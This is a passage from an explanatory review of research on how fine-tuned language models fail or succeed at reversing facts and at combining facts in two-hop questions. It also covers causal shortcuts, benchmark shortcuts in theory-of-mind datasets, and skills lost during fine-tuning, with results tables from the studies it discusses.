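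The bridge also creates a shortcut. A model can answer the second question by copying the name that follows "the wife of", but this rule implies that Bob's wife is Bob. The Llama model learned to do this almost perfectly within a few training steps, mostly stopped, and then slowly began again. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to this shortcut. Accuracy also fell with name length, from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names.

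### Hiding words instead of reordering them

Changing the objective can help a model learn a fact in the reverse direction without rewriting the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) introduced an early method, BICO, which let a Llama model use later words as well as earlier ones during fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, BICO produced the right name from a description 68% of the time, up from zero, but it barely helped with producing a description from a name.

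*Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which uses context from both sides, is immune to the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li reject BERT as a remedy because its forward retrieval was poor in the biography experiments. Kitouni and colleagues' results help reconcile these views. On pairs of invented codes, a model trained with a fixed share of the tokens masked scored 21% forwards and 22% backwards, so it did about equally poorly in both directions. If a name contains more tokens than the model ever has to fill in at once, part of the name is always visible.

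One remedy is to mask a random share of the text, from none to all of it. This is equivalent to averaging the training loss over every order in which a model could predict the tokens. A model trained this way scored 100% in both directions.

Any-order training also succeeded on a question where reversed text had failed. Golovneva and colleagues' models could name a person from all six facts 99% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. The researchers explain that a reversed biography puts the name after all the facts, so the model links it to the whole combination. With random masking, Kitouni and colleagues' model named the person from the birth date alone 68% of the time, probably because the mask sometimes hid the other facts. The studies differed in other ways too, including the number of people (100,000 and 10,000), so this only suggests that the objective was better. Random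 masking is also slow, because backward accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

Masked diffusion models, which fill in text over several rounds, apply random masking at full scale. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and three next-token models on facts in one direction. On the T-REx dataset, all five scored at least 83% in the trained direction. In reverse, LLaDA scored 81.5% and Dream 35%, while the next-token models scored between 0% (Qwen 3.5, a recent model designed for reasoning) and 2.8%. Dream's developers built it from a next-token model, which may explain its lower score.

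### Why masking one sentence helps with another

Jeon and colleagues point out that masking alone does not explain these results. Masking A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A when B is on its right. In the reversed question, "B is …", B is on the left, and the model has not been trained to predict A in that order.

Their explanation separates what a model stores from where it looks. In a one-layer model, the support that a visible B gives to the answer A is a product:

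α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, and α measures how much the blank position attends to B. Many current models encode position in a way that affects only α. Training on "A is B" with A hidden therefore increases Y(A, B), which the model can reuse when the order changes, provided it still attends to B.

Ordinary next-token training on the same sentence increases Y(B, A) instead, because A is the input and B is the word to be predicted. According to Jeon and colleagues, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified next-token model. The model's forward accuracy approaches 100%, while its reverse accuracy stays at chance.

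The explanation predicts that models should do worse in reverse if position also affects what they store. Jeon and colleagues found this when they trained one-layer models that differed only in how they encoded position. All scored above 98% in the trained direction on ten-token sequences. In reverse, the model with position mixed into the stored content scored 11.5%, the one with the encoding most common in current models scored 43.1%, and the one with the simplest attention rule scored 99.8%. The larger diffusion models showed the attention patterns and training effects that the theory predicts, but the proofs cover only one-layer models. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are reversible.

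### What the successful remedies share

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared objectives on four sets of reversed facts, including Berglund and colleagues' celebrity set. They trained BERT in its usual way and Gemma 3, a next-token model, on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words masked. This trains Gemma 3 to fill gaps while still generating text from left to right. Several other groups used the same celebrity set, which allows a rough comparison. In each case, the training text gave the name before the description, and the model was tested on producing the name from the description.

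| Remedy | What it changes | Model | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Golovneva and colleagues) | – | Llama 2 7B | 0% |
| Reversed text, names intact (Golovneva and colleagues) | Data | Llama 2 7B | 89.7% |
| Reversed random segments (Golovneva and colleagues) | Data | Llama 2 7B | 99.0% |
| Reordered phrases (Guo and colleagues) | Data | Llama 7B | 100% |
| BICO (as reported by Guo and colleagues) | Objective | Llama | 68% |
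| Masked words (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Objective | BERT-Large | 86.4% |
| Masked copy before the sentence (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Both | Gemma 3 4B | 45.0% |

The models and scoring rules differ, so small gaps between scores mean little. Data remedies have the highest scores here, but objective remedies also work. Reversing the text and masking A both make the model predict A after seeing B.

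Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether this practice was necessary by keeping the masked training but never hiding A, the name that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy on the reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test, even though the model could see A and B together, in both directions, in every example.

In another test, B was never hidden during training, so the model saw it only as context and did not learn to produce it. The model could not complete "A is …" with B, although that exact sentence was in its training data.

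### One fact or two

If these objectives taught a model one fact that it could use in both directions, its internal activations for the two directions should be related. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations just before the model filled in the answer, once for "A is …" and once for the reversed question. They measured the cosine distance between the two patterns and averaged it over 20 facts. The forward and reversed versions were far apart under both objectives.

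Distance alone is weak evidence, because the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activations should differ even if both answers come from the same stored fact. A second test addressed part of this problem by checking whether a consistent step linked the two distant patterns, much as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen" in some word representations. The researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the forward fact, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

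For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For BERT, it mostly failed to distinguish a fact and its reverse from two facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. This is the most likely interpretation, but a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the two.

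The models had learned the direction of the relation, not just that A and B go together. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not complete "glon are more dangerous than …" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that this could count as generalisation in behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues' theory is also compatible with separate entries. Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers, and masked training can increase both from a single sentence because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. The link from B to A carries over to a new word order, rather than a link from A to B that the model has learned to reverse.

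### Learning to reverse without practice

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that reversed text and masking sidestep the real problem. They trained ordinary next-token models on invented facts. Some facts appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn the general rule, and others appeared in only one. When each person or thing had its own single symbol, the models could reverse the one-way facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best scores from long training runs, but they show that next-token prediction does not rule out reversal.

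When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname, accuracy fell to 0%. They suggest two reasons. One is inconsistency: a model builds its representation of Mary in its lower layers when it reads her name, but in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and may never connect the two. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. If α and β are the activations that two names produce in a layer, a training step changes the representation of the first by:

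−η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α·β) g_b)

Here η is the step size, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients for the two representations. The second term is unwanted and grows as the activations overlap more, which tends to happen when the names share a token.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens in the entity's name. It could reverse facts without having seen them reversed, although it did worse with more layers or more shared names. Adding a memory layer that kept the names separate improved its performance considerably. The same layer did not help an ordinary model, so fixing the inconsistency was also necessary.

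The results for the identity bridge fit this account, since it worked almost perfectly for one-token names and poorly for three-token names. Together, the two studies also show that practice at getting from B to A is not necessary for every model, although it is for the masked objectives that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied.

Wang and Sun's solution is not ready for ordinary text because they had to tell the model where each entity appeared, and the memory layer relied on every entity having exactly one name. They acknowledge that both depend heavily on human help.

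### When a correct answer is not enough

Storing a fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, works as well as storing it once if the model only has to look up a name from a description. The difference matters for other uses of the fact. Wang and Sun cite a finding that correcting a stored fact in one direction does not correct it in the other, so a developer who relies on separate entries may have to check and update both.

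Reversal practice also leaves other uses of the same fact untrained. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could state people's birth dates almost perfectly and fine-tuned it to say whether the birth month was even. With 10,000 training examples, it was right only 76% of the time, although there are only 12 months to learn. Accuracy rose to 94% when training included examples that named the month first and the model also named the month before answering. Writing the month down puts it in the context, where the model can use it, but this does not help a model that cannot retrieve the name it is asked for.

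Wang and Sun provide the best evidence that a more unified memory would be useful. They trained a specialised model on thousands of invented facts about quantities, such as the value of X or the sum of X and Y, and asked it for values that took three steps to work out. The model had to combine facts stored in its parameters, yet it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general models from 2025 that had all the facts in their prompts. Ordinary transformers trained on the same facts failed. The problems were artificial and the model was built for them, but solving them required using stored facts in a new way, which answering reversed questions alone does not.

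## Fine-tuning on invented facts to test for reasoning

It is hard to test whether a model can combine real facts, because it may have seen the answer during training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year and then the host, but it could also answer "the United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's.

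Inventing the facts removes this ambiguity, as it did in the biography experiments. Here, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the invented facts, then ask questions whose answers follow from those facts but are not stated in the text. The model could still answer correctly by using a shortcut in the fine-tuning text, so the researchers have to rule that out separately.

### Mention order and causes

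Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events with names like "event67" and decided which caused which. They then used a program to generate 40,000 short passages about these events. In the first experiment, the passages gave only the order in which events happened, for example "event40 happened before event28". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 36,000 of these passages.

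They then tested the model on pairs in which X causes Y. Its answer was whichever of three statements it found most probable: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the test statement named the events in the same order as the training sentences:

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X named first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
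| Y named first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model takes the event mentioned first to be the cause, but given their other results, it had probably learned only which event name comes after which, much as in the reversal curse. After training on "X preceded Y", the model preferred "X is caused by Y", which makes the first event the effect. When the test statements used both mention orders, it chose X as the cause only 23% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing. It showed the same preference for non-causal statements such as "X is related to Y".

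Rewording 10% of the training sentences to name the events in the opposite order was enough to reduce the model's reliance on mention order. Using a larger model did not help, since versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters made the same error when the training sentences always named the events in the same order.

The researchers suspect that pretraining text encourages this shortcut. They searched the Pile, a public collection of such text, for 40 well-known causes and their effects. When a cause and its effect appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. This is weak support, because the other 39% were counterexamples, and a 10% share of counterexamples already helped in fine-tuning.

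### Taking "before" to mean "causes"

With the mention order randomised, the model drew some correct conclusions. When X happened before Y, it rejected the claim that Y caused X 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When two events happened in different places, it concluded that neither caused the other 84.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But it could not use statements about what would have happened otherwise. After training on statements that Y would not have happened without X, it identified X as the cause only 29% of the time.

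Randomising the order also showed that the models tended to infer that X caused Y simply because X happened first, an error known as the post hoc fallacy. All three sizes of Llama 2 did this more often than chance, and the larger models did it more. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it does not, the 7B model chose "causes" 71% of the time.

However, X caused Y in every test pair, so the answer counted as an error was true in the invented world. The researchers object to the inference because the order of two events does not show that one caused the other. A stronger test would include pairs in which one event follows another without being caused by it, so the shortcut would give a false answer.

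Joshi and colleagues then tried to remove the error by adding explicit statements to the training passages. Some stated a cause ("event10 can cause event12") and others denied one ("event6 does not cause event8"), even where the passage also said that event6 came first. When tested on other causal pairs, for which it had seen no such statement, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y".

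This shows that fine-tuning can stop a model from treating order as proof of cause. It does not show that the model learned to recognise causes, because "no causal relation" was false for every pair. Time order alone supports neither answer, and "cannot tell" was not an option. The model may have learned that an earlier event need not be a cause, or it may have learned to deny causes by default. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found a similar limit on a related task. Fine-tuning made models better at judging when a correlation shows a cause, but the skill was not robust.

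Later models made a similar error when reading stories in the prompt. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 generated stories. Some stories told the events backwards, for example a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards but much worse on those told backwards, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

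GPT-4o did much better when it first listed all the causes and effects in the story and the researchers took the answer directly from that list. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o saw both the list and the story and had to answer the question itself. The model could therefore extract the right structure, but it returned to the shortcut when the story was available.

Evidence from newer models is less clear. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two events in a passage happened first. GPT-6-Luna answered correctly for 44% of the pairs told in chronological order and 28% of those told in reverse. However, the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant for any of the four models once the analysis controlled for the distance between the sentences and which answer was correct.

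### Two facts that models could not combine

A two-hop question requires two facts, with the answer to one leading to the other. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of two people and a city. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Hay is the bridge, the intermediate answer that the question does not name.

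The researchers taught the models both facts in every set, using separate training examples and 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 sets, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once directly. These examples gave the models a chance to learn the general procedure. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 sets, which had no two-hop questions in training.

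After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on new two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer these questions immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy might have hidden partial progress, so the researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen assigned to the right city. It was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other test answers. After training on hundreds of examples of direct two-hop answers, the models still had not learned a procedure that worked for new people.

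### Trying to control the internal steps

One possible explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order across its layers, which a transformer runs in sequence. If it looks up Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but does not identify Hay as Russ's spouse until layer 20, it has already passed the layer it needs. If this were the only problem and the facts were spread randomly across layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would have been around 50%.

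Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling which layers of Llama 3 8B could change. They trained the model on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and then on the two-hop questions while updating every layer. They ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

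They also tried an auxiliary loss on the model's activations. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, whether the model reasons its way to "Showing" or memorises it. The extra term rewards the model for identifying Hay internally along the way:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

Here L_LM is the ordinary language modelling loss, and c sets the weight of the extra term. The researchers tried two versions of L_aux, both applied to h, the activation after layer 10 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge:

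- **Predicting the name:** L_aux = CE(e₂, W_U · RMSNorm(h)), with c = 0.01. The model's output layer, W_U, converts the rescaled activation into a score for every token. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the name of the bridge, e₂, gets a high probability.
- **Matching the name:** L_aux = −cos(W_E e₂, h), with c = 0.1. This rewards an activation that points in the same direction as W_E e₂, the vector the model uses when it reads the name.

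Neither version improved direct answers. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the new ones. The model had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question, even though it could name the new people's spouses when asked directly. An auxiliary loss can therefore produce the intermediate step on the training data without teaching the model how to compute it.

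The loss also did nothing to make the model use the bridge after identifying it. Balesni and colleagues suggest rewarding activations that affect the final answer, but this would require second-order gradients, which are difficult to compute when training is spread across many processors.

A different form of supervision, training a model on intermediate "thinking states", has worked better. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that this method gives two-hop accuracy similar to that of written reasoning. However, ordinary models already show some ability to combine facts on the dataset it used, so the result does not show that the method would solve the harder problem with invented people.

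### When models did combine facts

Balesni and colleagues had more success when they put the two facts about each couple in the same training document. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the new two-hop questions directly. Adding irrelevant details between the facts, such as the couple's heights and love of climbing, made little difference. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two facts, and it returned to chance with ten other couples.

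This is the weakest of the researchers' positive results. They point out that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn to link them directly without going through Hay. That shortcut would give the right answer to the two-hop question.

The model also did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. In that case it did not have to retrieve either fact from its parameters. Even combining facts that are in the prompt is difficult for some models. A 2026 part of the *Physics of Language Models* series reports tests of models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated who was born in the same year as whom. On questions that required following one such link, the best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage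 disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

The best evidence of reasoning came from tests that combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the claim that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked the model who created her favourite language. It had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document could have linked him to Nadia.

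Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, clearly above chance. It could have been expected to answer at most roughly 65%, because it often did not know the real fact. Results varied widely between subjects, but they show the model could sometimes combine two facts it had learned separately.

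Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge, Hay, causes trouble because the model learns it as an output when reading about Russ's marriage but needs it as an input to look up the birthplace. This resembles the inconsistency that Wang and Sun blamed for the reversal curse. The explanation fits the success of written reasoning, which turns the output into an input. It does not explain why real facts make such a difference, which the researchers leave as an open question.

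Taken alone, their experiment with invented couples would suggest that language models cannot combine facts internally, but their experiment with real facts shows that models sometimes can. They warn that artificial training setups can produce such misleading negative results, which they call "spurious failures". In their main experiment, for example, each bridge appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop training question, and earlier work had found that the ratio of two-hop to single facts matters. Success on real questions can also mislead, since it may come from memorised answers.

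### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

If the failure came only from adding facts through fine-tuning, models that learned the same kind of facts in pretraining should do better. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) tested this by extending Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Each of 100,000 people was given a friend and an enemy, which allowed two-hop questions such as when someone's friend was born. After pretraining on reworded biographies and fine-tuning on single-fact questions, small GPT-2 models correctly answered at least about 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions.

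The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text to pretraining, most of which combined two facts. They added the text for only some of the people and kept the rest for testing. Text that always named the middle person did not help, and accuracy was about 2% even for the people it covered. Text that left out the middle person's name raised accuracy for the people it covered to between 54% and 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions.

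Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in combined facts during pretraining. The result is at least strong evidence that the models learned links for particular people instead of a general procedure. Even the 76% may overstate how much the models reasoned, because some of the added text probably stated the combined facts used in the test.

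Changing the model's architecture has produced better results. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, invented two separate groups of 500 entities and trained small models on all the single facts about both groups, but on two-hop examples from only one. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never correctly answered more than 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other group.

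Zhang and Chen then built models that run the same layers twice. The first pass identifies the bridge and supplies it to the second in the form the model uses when it reads a name. This removes the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected. Two of the three versions answered almost all the new questions when training scored only the final answer. The third reached about 85% but later fell to between 6% and 56%. Its second pass could copy the answer to a single-fact question from the first, so the model no longer got enough practice at the lookup. Hiding the first pass's answer from the second raised this version's final accuracy in all four training runs.

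Success was less stable with ordinary next-token training, which scores every token. The best version reached an average peak of 78%, then declined to between 14% and 86% in different runs. During the decline it could still recall both facts but got worse at combining them. These were tiny models in an artificial language, so the results show that the problem is solvable in principle, but not that the same design would work at full scale.

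### Words that occur together

A model can also learn a fact in a form too narrow to reason with. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from knowing that "Paris" tends to follow "France" and "capital". A model that has learned only the word pattern answers a simple question correctly, but it is also likely to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is not".

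They tested the difference with 20 invented countries, each with a capital city that was famous for an animal. After fine-tuning, they compared two probabilities:

Negation ratio = P(city | "The capital of [country] is") ÷ P(city | "The capital of [country] is not")

A model that understands the fact should have a ratio well above 1. Models fine-tuned on plain statements of the facts had ratios close to 1, even though they had seen each fact in ten wordings. They did favour the right city over other cities, so they had learned which words go together but not what the sentence meant. Testing with the negation reveals that they relied on this word pattern as a shortcut.

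One remedy was to rewrite the training text to state the facts only indirectly. With real names in place of the invented ones, a passage might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. The colours change from passage to passage, and the wrong cities appear as often as the right one, so counting which words occur together is not enough to learn that Paris is the capital.

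The other remedy kept the plain statements but erased part of what the model had learned. Zhang and colleagues undid the fine-tuning changes one layer at a time and found that answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while tasks that required reasoning depended on the lowest third. They therefore fine-tuned the model, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original state, and fine-tuned it again on the same text. The reset removed much of the word pattern, so the loss rose and the lower layers could learn more from the text.

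The results for Llama 3 8B, which had to answer without written reasoning, were:

| Test | Plain statements | Plain statements, with reset | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Two-hop questions | 38.8% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Multi-hop questions about real facts | 61.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

Every method scored 100% on simple questions, so those questions could not reveal the problem. Indirect passages were clearly the better remedy and also raised two-hop accuracy from 35% to 91% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Resetting the upper layers helped less but does not require rewriting any text. Training only the lower layers from the start did not work, probably because the model then learned the word pattern in those layers.

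The 92.5% result is surprising next to the chance-level results for invented couples. Zhang and colleagues credit the removal of the word pattern, but the passages may also have given the model practice in using the bridge as an input, the step that Balesni and colleagues think is missing. To predict that the capital of France is green, for example, the model has to identify Paris internally and then find the colour of Paris in the passage. The dataset was also small, with 20 countries compared with 693 sets of people and cities, and nobody has yet shown that indirect passages would work in the larger experiment.

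Applying this remedy to ordinary text would be difficult. The researchers started with a list of facts and filled in templates, whereas a developer would first have to find the facts in each document. Zhang and colleagues expect this to require complex rewriting, perhaps by another language model.

### Adding a model's own inferences to the training data

A language model can often reason with a fact in its prompt but not with the same fact after being fine-tuned on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured this difference with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a training set of invented information or put all or a large part of that set in the prompt.

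One dataset contained syllogisms made from nonsense words. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. It copied the structure of real categories but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. The wrong answers in the test were true of some other category, which made the right answers harder to guess from familiar word combinations.

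Gemini generally did better with the information in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. It reversed Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts almost perfectly when they were in the prompt, but showed the usual reversal curse after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the larger dataset, where it scored above chance and other facts may have helped. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles to birds.

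The researchers used the model's ability to reason in context to improve its fine-tuning data in two ways. In the first, they asked a language model to reword and reverse each sentence. From "trillips are taller than zax", it could produce "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the whole training set in the prompt, picked out one document, and asked for everything that followed from combining it with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text and the added inferences.

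This made fine-tuning about as good as having the facts in the prompt for the reversed celebrity facts, and often better for the larger dataset. It even improved answers to reworded versions of the training facts. Splitting documents into separate sentences increased the benefit in some cases, because the model could no longer use one sentence to predict the next.

Adding inferences to the training set gives the model no new information, since the existing facts already implied them. It moves the reasoning from question time to training time. This is a practical way to teach a model a set of facts, but the model's correct answers are then weaker evidence that it has learned to reason, because some may have appeared among the added inferences and only needed to be recalled. A developer would also need to predict which inferences will matter or generate a very large number of them.

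In the hardest test in the larger dataset, the training text gave only one fact about some categories, the broader category they belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Gemini did poorly on these questions after fine-tuning, and having the facts in the prompt barely helped. The method also depends on the model being able to make the inference in context, so it helps little when the model can't. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and they caution that the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder.

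Researchers can also use invented facts to train a model to reason, instead of adding the conclusions of that reasoning to its training data. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models on problems generated by a rule-based program, including questions about invented people. Models that reasoned in writing improved on several sets of real multi-hop questions. Rewarding only the correct answer format did not produce this gain, so the models had learned more than how to present an answer. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better.

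## Fine-tuning on benchmark tasks and what transfers

Developers train a model on a proxy task in the hope that the skill it learns will carry over to something else. For example, they might train it on invented problems so that it reasons better about real facts. Benchmarks are a convenient source of proxy tasks because they come with thousands of questions and an answer key. But their designers usually meant them to measure a skill, and may not have checked whether a model could get the answers without that skill. Some models fine-tuned on benchmarks learned a skill that carried over, while others became worse at closely related tasks.

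### A theory-of-mind test with a one-line solution

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Tests often use stories in which someone misses an event. Suppose Anna puts an apple in a box and leaves, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the apple is, and the correct answer is the box. A second-order question asks what one character thinks another believes. Hi-ToM, a collection of such stories, includes questions up to the fourth order.

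*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that a model trained on Hi-ToM scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones, although longer chains of beliefs should be harder to follow. The researchers found that a model can correctly answer 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones, by saying where the object was when the first person named in the chain left. This rule is close to the intended one for first-order questions, since people don't see what happens after they leave, but for longer chains it ignores everyone else whose beliefs the question asks about.

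The researchers then audited eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions and answers from each dataset and asked it to suggest rules that might work without any reasoning about minds. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule h counted as a plausible shortcut if

A(h) − max(1/K, M) ≥ 0.2

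Here A(h) is the rule's accuracy, 1/K is the accuracy of guessing among K options, and M is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The difference also had to be statistically significant. A second check measured how much surface features, such as the length of an option or the words it shares with the story, reveal about which option is right.

Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. In FANToM, whenever one of the two options is that the text "does not provide" the information, the other option is correct. In ExploreToM, the answer to a question about rooms is almost always the only room the story mentions or the one it emphasises. For questions about containers, the last container mentioned is the right answer 72% of the time. These two rules together answer 87% of the dataset correctly, and a third rule about where things were at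 the beginning raises this to 91%.

The audit can detect only fairly crude shortcuts. It would not flag a rule that beat guessing by 15 percentage points, and the researchers accept that they may have missed other shortcuts. The four datasets they call shortcut-free are therefore better described as free of obvious shortcuts.

To see what the flawed data teach, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on ExploreToM and tested it on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM:

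| Fine-tuning on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| Reinforcement, with written reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| Reinforcement, answers only | 95.8% | 32.0% |

All three methods produced the same pattern, so the data are a more likely cause than the method. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own. The original model may sometimes have used that shortcut, so part of the drop may have come from replacing one shortcut with another. But a model that had learned to track beliefs would also do well on Hi-ToM, so scores of 31% to 33% are good evidence that these models had not learned to do so.

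The written reasoning also got worse. Language models acting as judges rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training on ExploreToM and 1.0 afterwards. In one example of reasoning learned from shortcut data, a model worked out where Jack thought some beans were. It then gave the same location as its answer to where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, without considering what Nathan or Emma knew.

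### Losing skills during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can do damage even when nobody has found a shortcut in the data. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways and has models work out each new rule from examples. One rule negates every result, so that 123 + 10 = −133. Another swaps two digits. If 1 and 2 are swapped, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. The new and ordinary answers match for about a fifth of the questions.

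The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy fell by 25.5 percentage points on digit swapping and barely changed on modular arithmetic (up 0.4 points). Only negation clearly improved (up 31.3 points). Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others.

Part of the problem was that the model had not learned the training tasks properly. After training on all nine rules, its accuracy on new digit-swapping questions still fell by 21.4 points, possibly because all the training data came from a single random seed, which also determines details such as which digits to swap. If those details varied little, the model could memorise them instead of reading the examples. Negation has no such details, and it transferred best. However, the rule that reverses the digits of each number has no such details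 either and was not as successful, so this explanation can account for only part of the results.

A version of Qwen that its developers had specialised in mathematics also adapted poorly to the new rules. With 64 examples in the prompt, it scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by ignoring the new rule. The general version scored 34.7%.

Models trained to write a chain of thought between special markers before they answer can also lose this behaviour during fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning datasets contain only questions and answers, so training on them does not reinforce it. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four such models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but no separately marked reasoning. They then counted how often the models produced valid reasoning, meaning reasoning that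 was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, whether or not it was correct.

On new chemistry questions, the share of responses with valid reasoning fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B after fine-tuning, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

Performance on other tasks fell. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped to 80%. It still wrote valid reasoning for 60% of the problems and got 98% of those right, which means it got only about 53% of the others right. The problems without valid reasoning may have been harder, but the result suggests that the model could still reason but did so less often. This failure is milder than the one in theory of mind, where the model's reasoning became illogical.

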